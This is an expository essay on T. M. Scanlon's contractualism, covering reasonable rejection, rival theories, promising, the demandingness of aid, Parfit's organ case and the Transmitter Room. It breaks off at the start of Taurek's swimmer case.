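# Scanlon's contractualism: why accept moral principles, what unifies the normative, and whose values a machine should follow

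## What does Scanlon's contractualism claim, and what is it meant to explain?

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in a 1982 article and developed in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong when the person who does it could not justify it to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. Scanlon meant the theory to explain both what people are thinking about when they wonder whether an act is wrong and why they should let the answer settle what they do. Philosophers sometimes use "contractualism" more loosely for any theory that bases morality on a contract. Scanlon's view is unusual among these theories because it does not depend on anyone having agreed to anything.

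### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* summarises the theory with one sentence from the book. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong in a given situation if it would be forbidden by "any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could ...".

A woman on her way to the office sees a man collapse on the pavement. Stopping to help would make her ten minutes late. Would it be wrong for her to walk on?

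On Scanlon's view she has to think about principles, which are general claims that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason for anyone to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. One candidate is that being slightly late is sufficient reason to leave a collapsed stranger where he lies. Because principles are for the "general regulation of behaviour", she must imagine people in general reasoning this way and living with the results. Anyone who collapsed in the street could then expect strangers to step round him. If passers-by had to stop, they would lose a few minutes now and then. Someone in the man's position has a strong reason to refuse the permissive principle, and the reasons of people in a hurry seem too slight to defeat that reason, so he could reasonably reject the principle. If the same is true of every other principle that would let her walk on, walking on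 is wrong.

"No one" gives each person a kind of veto, since a principle fails if a single person, in any of the positions it creates, has sufficient reason to reject it. "Reasonably" keeps the veto from being arbitrary. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a 2025 draft paper, Scanlon explains that he means by it what a person has sufficient reason to do given a specified range of considerations, much as it is reasonable to believe what one's evidence supports. The considerations here are the ways in which living under a principle would affect people's own lives. They also include the effects on other people's lives, because Scanlon assumes that the people rejecting principles are themselves looking for principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. The formula omits this assumption, but another sentence of the book states it, which Reynolds quotes in *A Realist About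 Reasons*, an interview with Scanlon. Strength of feeling does not count, so someone may detest a principle and still have no sufficient reason to reject it.

In *Contractualism*, Suikkanen explains why Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject rather than what they accept. On a simpler theory, an act is right if the people it affects accept the justification offered to them. But some people think so little of their own interests that they will settle for less than everyone else and will not object even to bad treatment. The simpler theory would make it right to treat them badly. On Scanlon's version, they could reasonably reject the justification, whatever they say about it. The words "informed" and "unforced" also rule out consent from people who do not know what they are agreeing to or are in no position to refuse.

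The phrase "any set of principles" is harder to interpret. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, points out that an uncontroversial principle, such as that people should in general keep their promises, does not by itself forbid any particular act, because it has endless possible exceptions. Only a complete set of principles could do that. But there may well be two or more reasonable complete sets, and if adopting one means rejecting the others, then every set can reasonably be rejected and it seems to follow that no act is ever wrong. Adams avoids this result by reading "reject" as "refuse to treat as an acceptable basis for justifying a person's conduct". Someone can live by one set and still accept that a person who lives by another has justified their conduct. Several sets may then survive the test, and an act is wrong if all of them forbid it. Adams leaves open whether they would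 all forbid enough.

"Agreement" is the word most likely to mislead. Scanlon's claim concerns what people would have good reason to reject, which does not depend on whether they would in fact agree. The television comedy *The Good Place* brought his book to a wide public, and Scanlon told Reynolds that he admired the show but disagreed slightly with its creator, who presents contractualist justification as an actual attempt to persuade people.

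### From the 1982 article to the 2025 draft

Scanlon's contractualism grew out of his work on rights. Darwall recounts in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that Scanlon's papers of the 1970s defended rights by pointing to the urgent interests they protect, an approach Scanlon then called consequentialist in a broad sense. By the time of "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" (1982), he had come to doubt that the notion of well-being could play so large a role, and he turned from the value of outcomes to the grounds people's interests give them for accepting or rejecting principles. In the same article, he explained why people care about morality by tracing moral motivation to a desire to be able to justify oneself to others. Hieronymi recalls in *Of Metaethics and Motivation* that Scanlon thought philosophers had undervalued contractualism as an account of this motivation.

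The desire raised the question of whether someone who lacked it would have any reason to be moral. Scanlon told Foisneau and Munoz-Dardé, in *The path to What We Owe to Each Other*, that he avoided this question for about ten years, until he saw that the idea of reasonable rejection also depended on what reasons are. In the summer of 1993 or 1994 he began writing out what he believed, expecting to conclude that many but not all reasons depend on desires. By the next day he had convinced himself that none do. On his account, wanting a drink of water already involves seeing the relief of one's thirst as a reason to drink. The 1998 book therefore begins with reasons and presents the moral theory only in its fourth and fifth chapters.

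Scanlon has since become one of the theory's more persistent critics. Suikkanen records that in 2004 he withdrew his description of it as an account of the property of moral wrongness. He identifies further difficulties in an essay in *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (Stepanians and Frauchiger 2021). He goes further in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, which he presented at a colloquium of the New York University School of Law on 9 October 2025 and which has apparently not appeared in print since. He writes there that he made two contributions to the subject, a specific theory and the name "contractualism", and that both "may well have been mistakes". He somewhat regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when in his view it rests on facts about the reasons people have, but he has not thought of a better one. He also finds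 "serious problems" in the formula, including its handling of cases where numbers matter. He does not regret proposing it, because he thinks the way to make progress with the vague idea of justifiability to others is to state precise versions and see where they go wrong.

### Content and acceptance

In the same draft, Scanlon says that contractualism aims to answer two questions. The question of content is what we are thinking about when we ask whether an act is right or wrong. The question of acceptance is what reason people have to treat moral principles as normally overriding. He avoids the traditional wording, "Why be moral?", because it covers only an agent's own conduct, whereas anyone who accepts a principle also accepts a limit on what they may demand of others. The woman on her way to work needs a reason to stop. But if the principle did not require her to stop, the man on the ground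 would need a reason to accept being left there, which people tend to forget when they complain that a moral theory demands too much.

Scanlon thinks a complete and consistent list of right and wrong acts would be a fine thing to have, but it would leave us wondering why the list should govern our lives, since it might be no more than a tidy version of what our society had drilled into us. He finds the same worry in Elizabeth Anscombe and Jeremy Bentham, who share little else. Anscombe argued that the idea of a moral law becomes empty once people stop believing in God as its lawgiver. Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued that words like "ought" and "wrong" have a meaning only when we tie them to the principle of utility. Scanlon agrees with both that morality needs some such backing. He also agrees with Bentham that the right account of what morality requires can supply it,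 but he thinks Bentham chose the wrong account.

Explaining why people should do what is right runs into what Suikkanen describes as Prichard's dilemma, after the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard. If we say that people should do what is right because it is right, we have explained nothing. If we say that others will shun them otherwise, we have given the wrong kind of reason, one that hardly anybody would recognise as the reason not to leave a man lying in the street. So whatever makes an act wrong must itself be something that people have reason to care about. Scanlon proposes that living with others on terms we can justify to them is worth wanting for its own sake.

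A reader might refuse to ask why we should accept moral principles. On Scanlon's reading, Prichard never asks this because he uses "ought" in only one sense, so once he knows what a person ought to do, no further question remains. Scanlon can ask it only because he treats the notion of a reason as basic. He considers this a strength but concedes that others may think it invites scepticism.

Scanlon himself raised the other difficulty in his 2017 conversation with Foisneau and Munoz-Dardé. He worried that he had moved too easily between a general idea of justifiability (what others have, all things considered, sufficient reason to accept) and the particular test in his 1998 formula, which admits only certain kinds of reasons. Someone could agree that we should care about justifying our acts to others and still hold that what justifies an act is, say, the happiness it produces. Scanlon does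 not think this is fatal, but it means that the considerable appeal of justifiability in general does not automatically extend to the formula.

### The part of morality that the theory covers

In 1982 Scanlon thought he was giving an account of morality. By 1998 he had narrowed the subject, and he used the case of parents to explain why to Reynolds. A contractualist can derive a duty to look after one's children, because if you deliberately put people where they will need your help, you must not then withhold it, just as you may not drop people in a desert and never take them to water. The derivation is sound, but a parent who gave it as his reason for feeding his children would strike everyone as a monster. Scanlon concluded that the word "morality" covers several subjects, which are distinct because we have different reasons to care about them. He kept the one named in his book's title,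 *What We Owe to Each Other*. This subject, also called narrow morality, is the part of morality in which one person can have a complaint against another.

Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* explains that Scanlon accepts that people who use "moral" in a wider sense may be right about the range of reasons they include, and only denies that contractualism will explain them all. The destruction of a species could be morally objectionable in this wider sense even if it left nobody worse off, and cruelty to animals raises a similar issue.

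Narrowing the theory's scope in this way is partly a retreat, but it follows from how Scanlon sets up the problem. If the reason for accepting moral standards were that God commands them, they would cover whatever God had commanded. Scanlon's reason is that we want to be able to justify ourselves to one another, so the standards cover the parts of life where such justification is possible. The narrowing also makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can always say that an awkward case lies outside what we owe to each other. That reply is convincing only if there are independent grounds for excluding the case.

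### Interactive justification and the rival views

Scanlon describes contractualist justification as "reductive" and "interactive". It is reductive because the principles depend on individuals' reasons for wanting their lives to go, or not to go, in certain ways. If the man on the pavement has a right to help, a contractualist has to explain that right and so cannot use it as a premise. The justification is interactive because a person's reason for rejecting a principle counts as sufficient only after we have weighed it against the reasons of people in other positions, who may want the protection or freedom the principle would give them.

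The political philosopher Gerald Gaus also thinks that moral rules must be justifiable to each person, but his test does not weigh one person's objections against another's. As Scanlon reports it, the test requires every citizen to have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule on the matter. The reasons that count are those that follow from the citizen's own values and moral opinions, so long as others find them intelligible. A citizen who cares nothing for strangers, or who believes that people who collapse in the street are mostly drunks and deserve no help, would have no reason by his own standards to want a rule that he must stop for them, and his refusal would be enough to block it. On Scanlon's test, his refusal would not be enough. He could object, as anybody might, that stopping would take up his time, but that objection would have to be weighed against the needs of the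 people who had collapsed. His low opinion of them would not count as an objection, because it is not a way in which the rule would burden his life.

Gaus thinks that respect for persons requires his test. Scanlon responds by asking about respect for people whose needs go unmet because someone thinks them unworthy. This is a good question, but it will not persuade a reader who already shares Gaus's idea of respect. Scanlon acknowledges this when he calls the disagreement a moral one in a broad sense. He starts from a view about how we have reason to live with others, and does not claim to derive it from neutral premises.

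Scanlon says that justification is not interactive for David Gauthier either. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier revived the contractarianism of Thomas Hobbes, for whom morality consists of the forms of cooperation from which self-interested people all gain. A contractarian also wants to justify himself to others, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only to get them to do what serves his interests. Faced with the man on the pavement, Gauthier would ask whether each person concerned stands to gain from a general practice of stopping, while Gaus would ask whether each has reason, by his own standards, to prefer a rule of stopping to no rule.

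John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract in political philosophy, brings in other people's reasons differently. To settle the basic framework of a society, he imagines people choosing its principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides from them who they are. Each wants the best for himself but has to consider every position, since he could turn out to be anybody. Applied to private conduct, Rawls's question would be which rule you would choose if you did not know whether you would be the one hurrying past or the one lying there. Scanlon's people know who they are, and they attend to each other's reasons because they want to justify themselves to each other. As early as 1982, Scanlon doubted that self-interest combined with ignorance adequately represented this.

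A utilitarian would ask whether stopping produces more total happiness than walking on. He and Scanlon reach the same verdict in this case, but for different reasons. Scanlon thinks that the pull we feel towards people in desperate need is best understood as the thought that we owe it to them to help, rather than the thought that their suffering is bad. The two views also allow different kinds of objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The loss of welfare may be identical, but a person burdened because of his race can also object to the failure of respect. Objections also differ from pains in that a person can withdraw her objection when she sees that someone else's claim is more pressing, whereas seeing this would not end her headache.

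However, interaction tends to make the theory demanding. If ten minutes of one person's time cannot outweigh a stranger's life, it is hard to see why a month's salary should, when it could save a life in another country. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Scanlon quotes, concluded in 2003 that comparing objections in this way leads to "an exceedingly demanding principle of aid". She thinks this is appropriate given the present state of the world, but objects that the theory would be too demanding even in a better one. Scanlon accepts that his theory has this tendency, while Gauthier and Gaus avoid it by leaving interaction out. How demanding the theory is depends on which reasons count for and against a principle, especially whether they extend beyond the gains and losses of a single case.

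## How do we tell whether a principle can reasonably be rejected?

On Scanlon's view, to decide whether it is wrong to employ ten-year-olds in a workshop, we have to ask whether people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. García Gibson (2018) uses child labour to explain this test in *Contractualismo, autonomía y pobreza extrema*.

### Going through the test

We start with a candidate principle, for instance that an employer's need for cheap workers is sufficient reason to hire a child. We also need at least one alternative, such as a principle that forbids employing children altogether. Nearly every principle burdens somebody, so we learn little from a principle's burdens until we know what burdens the alternatives would impose.

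For each principle, we then imagine that nearly everyone reasons and acts by it, and we list the positions that people would occupy. Scanlon calls these positions "standpoints", and Suikkanen explains that they are the lives people would come to live under the principle. If a principle allows employers to hire children, the standpoints include those of children who work instead of going to school, employers who save on wages, and parents who rely on what their children earn.

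For each position, we ask what someone in it could say against the principle. The objection must rest on a personal reason, meaning one based on how living under the principle would affect that person's own life. An economist who objects that child labour holds back national growth has not yet given a personal reason, but someone kept poor by the slow growth could. The reason must also be generic, meaning that anyone in the position would have it, whatever their particular tastes. García Gibson's example is that everyone has reason to want to mature normally in body and mind, which working through childhood would prevent. This objection stands even if a particular boy loves the workshop and hates school, because the principle would apply to children in general.

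The child's objection to the permissive principle is much stronger than the employer's objection to a ban, since he can hire adults at a higher wage. But a child whose family would go hungry without her earnings also has a serious objection to the ban, so we should look for a third principle, perhaps one that allows a few hours of light work after school. If nobody's objection to that principle is as serious as these, people could reasonably reject the other two. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* (Salomon 2024) sets out the two ways to defeat a principle. Your objection may be stronger than anyone else's reason for wanting it, or an alternative may give people enough of what they want from it without raising an objection as serious as yours.

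In the last step, as García Gibson describes it, we find the strongest objection that any single person has to each principle. The principle whose strongest objection is weakest survives, though there will usually still be objections to it. If that principle forbids employing ten-year-olds, employing them is wrong. Whether many weaker objections can ever add up to defeat a stronger one is a separate problem.

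García Gibson thinks this comparison largely answers Thomas Nagel's worry that every principle about helping the very poor might be open to reasonable rejection, by the poor if it requires too little and by the affluent if it requires too much. If we compare the two objections, one should be weaker, and the principle it opposes cannot reasonably be rejected. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Nagel's worry to the idea that what a person can reasonably reject depends partly on that person's own perspective. In that case, rich and poor might rank the same two objections differently without either making a mistake. García Gibson's reply therefore works only if an objection has the same strength whoever assesses it.

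### What makes an objection strong enough

Scanlon holds that a person can reasonably reject a principle if she has sufficient reason to reject it. The word "reasonable" can sound moral, because we also call people unreasonable to blame them for ignoring the interests of others. Scanlon thinks this blame comes from our assumptions about which interests they should have considered and how much, not from the word itself. Critics suspect that judging what is reasonable still involves moral judgements, an objection that belongs with the question of what reasonable rejection explains.

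For Scanlon, to say that the child's reason outweighs the employer's is only to say that the child's reason is sufficient for rejecting the principle, even when we take the employer's reason into account. He denies that reasons have weights we could measure separately and then compare. Quantities can help us decide, since anyone has more reason to avoid five hours of pain than five minutes of it, but we always need a further judgement to get from an amount of pain to the strength of a reason.

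In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit says that the strength of an objection depends partly on the size of the burden on the person objecting, but may also depend on how badly off she is and whether she is responsible for her situation. Someone who will otherwise die at 30 seems to have a stronger claim to five more years of life than someone who will otherwise die at 70, though both would gain the same amount of time. Scanlon is inclined to agree.

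Some objections have little to do with well-being, such as the objection to burdens assigned by race. A person can have such an objection even when she would gain nothing from the alternative she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A principle could let only members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. Someone outside the minority could object to this even if she would prefer a principle that kept everybody off.

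Contractualists also disagree about when to take up a person's standpoint. Suikkanen describes a policy of conducting painful medical experiments on a few people, chosen at random and against their will, for the benefit of everyone else. Suppose that each person has a 0.999 chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.001 chance of a harm worth −1,000. The policy then has an expected value of 98.9 for each person, so nobody has much reason to object in advance, but the people chosen have strong reasons to object once the experiments begin. In Scanlon's 1998 theory, objections depend on how lives actually turn out under a principle, which seems right here.

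Judging objections to a principle by how people's lives turn out seems wrong in a case that Suikkanen takes from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying. About a thousand children would die under the second vaccine, and since death is worse than a paralysed leg, their objections would rule it out on this view. Yet most people would choose the second vaccine for their own child. Suikkanen regards the dispute as unresolved, so the instruction to imagine each person's standpoint doesn't settle whether to judge by how their lives turn out or by their chances beforehand.

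### Why we judge principles and not single acts

Some philosophers hold a simpler view, act contractualism, which skips principles and asks whether anyone could reasonably object to a particular act. Scanlon resists it because people have reason to care about more than the effects of particular acts and the burden of performing them.

Whether a principle can reasonably be rejected depends partly on how small burdens build up within a single life. Scanlon quotes Parfit on pollution, where one act may cost each person it affects less than ten cents, or shorten her life expectancy by less than a minute. Nobody has much of a complaint about one such act. But if a great many people act this way, the same person bears all those small losses, and she can object to a principle that permits it. Burdens can also build up for the people a principle requires to act. Giving up one afternoon to help someone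 is a small burden, but a principle that required it whenever the occasion arose might take most of one's afternoons.

People also want to be able to count on how others will behave. Scanlon calls this security, a word he borrows from John Stuart Mill, and his example is privacy. Even if nobody happens to read your letters or come into your house uninvited, you may still worry that someone will. You also want to be justified in believing that nobody will intrude. Other people's general acceptance of a principle against intruding can justify that belief, but no single act of staying out of your house could.

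Scanlon takes the point from Mill, who complained that Bentham judged an act only by its consequences, or by the consequences of similar acts if people generally performed them, and so overlooked security. Scanlon had already allowed for security in 1998. In a passage that Salomon quotes, he wrote that in judging a principle we must consider what it would be like to have people "licensed and directed to think" as it requires. A principle that let your neighbours enter your house whenever they had a good enough reason would change your life even if they seldom had one, because they would always be entitled to consider entering.

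Salomon points out that this makes the test depend on an imagined world in which people generally accept the principle. The real world may be very different, which is a problem when others do not comply.

### The example of promising

In 1998 Scanlon proposed Principle F, a principle about promises. The full text, which Salomon gives, has six conditions and is hard to follow, mainly because of what each party has to know about the other. In simpler terms, suppose you deliberately lead me to expect that you will do something unless I release you. You know that I want to be sure of it, you mean to make me sure, and you have good reason to think you have succeeded. We both know all this, and each of us knows that the other knows it. Then you must do it unless I release you or there is some special justification for not doing it.

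Nobody could reasonably reject this principle. People have strong reason to want to be able to rely on assurances and to give them, since a person whose word is worthless will find it hard to get others to plan around him. The principle burdens people who would rather not do what they promised, but their objection is weak because they could have avoided the burden by not giving the assurance.

The difficult part is the "special justification". Suppose a man has promised to drive his neighbour to the airport, and she has turned down another lift because of it. Before they set off, somebody else needs him.

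Suppose a man has promised to drive his neighbour to the airport, but finds a cyclist bleeding outside his house. If promises were binding whatever happened, he would have to leave her there and drive his neighbour. The cyclist could die, while the neighbour would miss a flight if the man stopped to help. Anyone in the cyclist's position could reasonably reject a principle that made no exception for her.

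We might then go to the other extreme and say that a promise stops being binding whenever breaking it would benefit a third person more than keeping it would benefit the person who received it. The man could then save the cyclist. But he could also break his promise when nobody is hurt and his cousin wants help moving a piano, as long as the help would be slightly more useful to her than the lift would be to the neighbour. We have to look beyond Saturday morning to see the problem, since breaking the promise may even seem sensible in that one case. If people in general reasoned this way, the neighbour would have known all along that he was promising to drive her only if nothing slightly more useful turned up, and she would have had no reason to turn down the other lift. As Scanlon says, assurances would become meaningless, and everyone who wants to give or receive them has sufficient reason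 to reject the principle.

A principle between these two allows a person to break a promise when this is the only way to help someone in serious need. It covers the cyclist but not the cousin. Scanlon does not think we can say in the abstract how serious the need must be, and he calls the principle a "schema" because it leaves this to our judgement. To make that judgement, we have to ask how much a given exception would damage people's ability to give and rely on assurances, and whether the need is great enough to justify the damage. An exception for people who are bleeding to death would do very little harm, since most of us would still promise and accept lifts if we knew about it.

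Deathbed promises are harder because the person who received the promise is dead and will not be inconvenienced, so any important good can seem enough to justify breaking it. Scanlon thinks the question is whether people's reasons for wanting to be able to make promises that bind even after the recipient's death are sufficient to reject a principle that permits breaking them. He does not claim that the answer is obvious, and he thinks this explains why such promises trouble us.

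W. D. Ross would have described the airport case differently. He held that we have several prima facie duties, including keeping promises and helping others. We would have to fulfil each one if no other morally significant feature of the situation counted against it. When two of them conflict, we must judge which is "more incumbent" in the circumstances. The man in the driveway has a duty of fidelity to his neighbour and a duty of benevolence to the cyclist, and he has to see that the second is weightier.

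Scanlon acknowledges that his schemas resemble Ross's prima facie duties, since both allow exceptions. But he says we are asking which exceptions a principle of promising must contain so that nobody has sufficient reason to reject it, rather than comparing the stringency of two duties. He anticipates the objection that he has merely restated what we already believe about promises, and answers that he is explaining why we should believe it, in terms of people's reasons.

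This is an advantage over Ross, though it does not settle more cases. Someone who is unsure whether a need is serious enough will still be unsure after reading Scanlon. But he will know to think about what people need promises for, whereas Ross can only tell him to look at the two duties again.

The example also helps with a familiar objection to rule-based theories. A rule utilitarian says that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most happiness. But if breaking a rule on some occasion would produce even more happiness, it is hard to see why a utilitarian should keep it, and the theory may "collapse" into one that judges each act separately. Scanlon thinks contractualism avoids this because it would collapse only if people had to accept an exception to a principle whenever the benefit of a particular breach exceeded the harm. They can refuse such an exception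 if security has some weight of its own, as it clearly does for the woman with the suitcase.

### How much do we have to give up for others?

A more important test for security is whether it can limit what we have to sacrifice. Under the Rescue Principle, which Scanlon defended in 1998, it is wrong to refuse to make a small or even moderate sacrifice that would spare someone a very bad fate. García Gibson adds that the limit on required sacrifice could depend partly on what a person has already given.

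Scanlon contrasted this with a principle he thought intolerably intrusive, under which you may never give your own interests more weight than the similar interests of others. In García Gibson's example, if you are about to redecorate your house but could more efficiently redecorate someone else's, you have to redecorate theirs instead. Living this way would mean constant interruption. The poor would have to live by the principle too, so they have reason to object to it, like everyone else.

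Few people would defend that principle, but Elizabeth Ashford defends one that is harder to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry on contractualism she co-wrote, calls it the Stringent Principle. Like the Rescue Principle, it applies only when you can prevent something very bad, but it requires a great sacrifice instead of a moderate one. For example, you might have to give most of your income to aid agencies and spend much of your spare time raising funds.

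García Gibson reconstructs her argument with an office worker who plays in a sports team twice a week and is saving for a holiday home. Giving these up would be a real loss. But if the time and money could keep another person from going hungry and perhaps from dying, that person has a much stronger objection to a principle that lets the office worker keep them than the office worker has to one that requires her to give them up. The same comparison applies to each further sacrifice, until giving more would leave the office worker about as badly off as the people she is helping.

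García Gibson cites an estimate that saving a person from extreme poverty costs between $2,500 and $3,000. He reckons that if the roughly one billion people in rich countries saved all 1.29 billion people then in extreme poverty, each would owe between $3,225 and $3,870. If half of them gave nothing, the other half would have to pay twice as much or leave 645 million people without help. The figures are dated and very rough, but they show that a duty that looks manageable when everyone shares it can grow quickly if some people give nothing.

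Many philosophers turned to contractualism because they hoped to avoid the demands of utilitarianism. *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (Ashford, 2003) argues that, in the present state of the world, the contractualist's duties to help people in need are not significantly lighter than the utilitarian's. Ashford adds that a plausible form of utilitarianism, unlike contractualism, would become considerably less demanding if the world improved.

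Rahul Kumar tried to defend a more moderate view in 2000. In Salomon's summary of his argument, a person can spend a spare twenty dollars at the cinema or give it to a charity that will certainly feed someone. The meal matters more than the film. But if people had to prevent another person's loss whenever they could do so by bearing a smaller loss themselves, they would have too little control over their lives to make and carry out plans. A person who helps others from time to time may therefore sometimes go to the cinema.

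Kumar has identified something that people have strong reason to want, control over their own lives, and he could not have found it by looking at the twenty dollars alone. Salomon notes that Kumar's critics doubt whether this control matters enough to outweigh the needs of the starving. A starving person has very little control over her life, so she could use Kumar's argument to demand a principle that would give her some.

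García Gibson grants Ashford that certain kinds of well-being take priority over autonomy, which he understands as being the author of one's own life. But he argues that if autonomy has any weight at all, the duty to help cannot be maximally demanding. This seems correct, since even a small additional reason against helping should end the duty somewhat before the helper reaches destitution. It may not end very much earlier, though, so the office worker could still lose the holiday home, the sports team and most of her salary.

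### Grey's organ

Parfit pressed the same problem in *On What Matters* (2011), using what he called the Greater Burden Claim, which he drew from Scanlon's book. It holds that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Parfit imagined that Grey could give one of his organs to White. Grey would lose a few years of life, say four, and White would gain many more, say thirty.

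Most people think that giving up the organ would be admirable of Grey but not required. Yet White loses thirty years if Grey keeps it, while Grey loses only four if he gives it away. The Greater Burden Claim therefore implies that Grey cannot reasonably reject a principle that requires the gift, and that White can reasonably reject one that lets Grey refuse. The same argument would apply to Grey's money and free time, so he would have to hand over anything that someone else could put to significantly better use.

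Scanlon replied in the 2025 draft that Parfit had repeated Bentham's mistake. Parfit considers only what Grey and White stand to gain or lose from this one operation, but the Greater Burden Claim was supposed to cover all the effects of living under a principle. Under a principle that entitles people to demand organs, anyone might benefit from the entitlement and might also have to give an organ to someone else, so White has to consider both possibilities.

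And White would not get the thirty years he hopes for. Suppose that he receives the organ and that ten years later, when he has twenty years left, a child appears who would gain sixty years from it. By the principle that gave him the organ, he must now pass it on, so he gets only ten years. Scanlon says that since White could keep the organ only until someone came along who would benefit more, he has much less reason to insist on the principle.

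Scanlon compares White's mistake to the one in Kant's example of the lying promise. A man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, which he does not intend to do. If everyone were permitted to do this, and people knew it, nobody would lend him money because he promised to repay it. Similarly, White wants to keep an organ under a principle that would let nobody keep an organ securely. Kant thinks the lying promise is wrong because it involves a contradiction in what the man wills. Scanlon instead asks whether White, once he understands how little he would gain, has sufficient reason to reject the principle that lets Grey keep his organ. Scanlon thinks he does not, but admits that this "may be disputed".

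There are good grounds for disputing it. The principle transfers an organ only when the next person would gain more than the present owner would lose. With the figures above, the first operation adds 26 years of life overall and the second adds another 40. The principle makes each person's lifespan less certain but longer on average. Someone who was as likely to need an organ as to lose one might think this worthwhile. White could also propose amending the principle so that a person who receives an organ may keep it for good, which would secure his thirty years. Grey's organ would still be at risk, but Scanlon could no longer say that White's demand was self-defeating. He would have to defend Grey by appealing to the importance of secure possession for people who were born with healthy organs.

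Scanlon also helps with the first of these problems by distinguishing two easily confused questions. The first is whether, thinking only of myself, I would have sufficient reason to give up my right to keep my organs in return for a right to demand other people's. The second is whether the benefit of having a right to other people's organs is sufficient reason for me to reject a principle that lets them keep their organs.

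If the answer to the first question is no, the answer to the second must also be no, but a yes to the first doesn't settle the second. A cautious person might prefer to keep what he has and a bolder one to take the gamble, and both might be choosing reasonably. But if the bolder person rejects the principle that lets people keep their organs, he is choosing for everyone, and he takes away an option that the cautious person had sufficient reason to prefer. He then has to weigh another reason against rejecting the principle, which is that people want to make this kind of choice for themselves.

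This makes Grey's position much stronger. It also fits the fact that bold people could form an organ-sharing club under the permissive principle, while cautious people could not opt out of a compulsory scheme. It is less satisfactory for White if he was born with the disease. He never had a healthy organ to gamble with, no club would want him, and the fact that others value the choice is little comfort to him. Scanlon says that each individual is both a possible donor and a possible recipient. This is reasonable to say of people in general, but it is not true of everyone from the start.

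### The drowning child

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond and can save it with little sacrifice. Scanlon agrees that the passer-by must do so, and he can explain why the case differs from Grey's. A right to rescue does not undermine itself, because the rescued child does not have to go back into the water when somebody needier comes along. The child may have to save someone else one day, but only if the sacrifice is similarly small. So the reason for wanting rescue to be compulsory keeps its full strength and easily outweighs the reason for wanting dry shoes.

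The burden of rescuing children could grow for somebody who lived beside the pond and walked past it every day while unsupervised children played there. Scanlon leaves open how many rescues she would have to perform, but he thinks the burden gives her reason to reject a principle that allows everyone else to do nothing when they could put up a fence or pay for a lifeguard.

Giving money to the very poor resembles the pond case more than the organ case. If three thousand dollars saves someone's life, she keeps that benefit even if someone with a stronger claim appears later. The argument from self-defeating demands therefore gives an affluent person little defence against Ashford's argument. The affluent person has to appeal instead to an interest in being free from constant claims on their income. Scanlon insists that we weigh this against poor people's interest in being able to rely on help,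 which is also a form of security. He accepts the result, claiming to have shown only that we need not give up whatever others could use better, and allowing that more specific duties to aid "may themselves be quite demanding". His reply succeeds against the sweeping requirement that Parfit attributed to him, but it does not answer most of Ashford's argument.

He also concedes a problem with his account of Grey's case. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how the reasons for wanting secure possession of one's organs compare with the reasons for wanting to be able to demand help. If our judgement about Grey rested on that comparison, we would expect to be less confident in it. An unclear comparison may be just what we should expect when we are unsure how much we owe to the poor, but hardly anyone is unsure about Grey.

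Scanlon responds by asking what the alternative would be. We could say that Grey's right to his organ is simply a moral fact, independent of anyone's reasons for wanting such a right. White, who is dying, could then ask why he should accept it, and we would have nothing more to tell him. Scanlon also considers the less flattering possibility that when we judge that Grey may keep the organ, we are only interpreting the standards that people around us generally accept. We value the protection these standards give us and would like to believe that everyone has reason to accept them. Contractualism would then be an attempt to supply that reason by revising our idea of what morality is about.

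## Can the claims of many outweigh the claim of one?

Grey's organ could help only one person, White. If it could have saved five people, we might expect Grey to find it harder to justify keeping it. Under Scanlon's 1998 theory, the number would have made almost no difference, because each of the five could object only on their own behalf, and none would have a stronger objection than White has. Under this rule, which Parfit calls the individualist restriction, a person who rejects a principle must appeal to what it would do to a single person and may not add several people's losses together.

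The restriction comes from the idea of justifying oneself to each person. If I leave you to drown, I have to answer your objection that you will die. Your neighbour may die as well, but that is her objection to make. Scanlon also wanted to avoid utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the restriction with Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. I may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist for the sake of many comfortable hours later, since all of them belong to my life. But if I suffer so that a thousand strangers can be slightly more comfortable, their comfort doesn't compensate me.

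### The Transmitter Room

In Scanlon's best-known example, a television technician called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room. Heavy equipment has fallen on his arm, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait until the match ends, he will be in agony for another hour, though his injury will get no worse. Must they free him now, however many people are watching?

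For a utilitarian, whether to free Jones depends on how many people are watching. Suppose that his hour of pain is ten million times as bad as missing a quarter of an hour of football. His colleagues should then free him if five million people are watching and leave him where he is if fifty million are. Most people find this conclusion appalling, and choosing a different ratio does not avoid it, because the losses of a large enough audience will always outweigh Jones's pain.

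Under the individualist restriction, we compare Jones's objection to an hour of electric shocks with any one viewer's objection to missing part of a match. No single person misses fifty million quarters of an hour, so nobody has an objection that could compete with Jones's. In a passage that Parfit quotes, Scanlon wrote in 1998 that the sum of the viewers' benefits "has no justificatory weight".

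### One swimmer or five

The restriction works much less well when people on both sides face the same harm. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from an article by John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone she leaves behind will drown.

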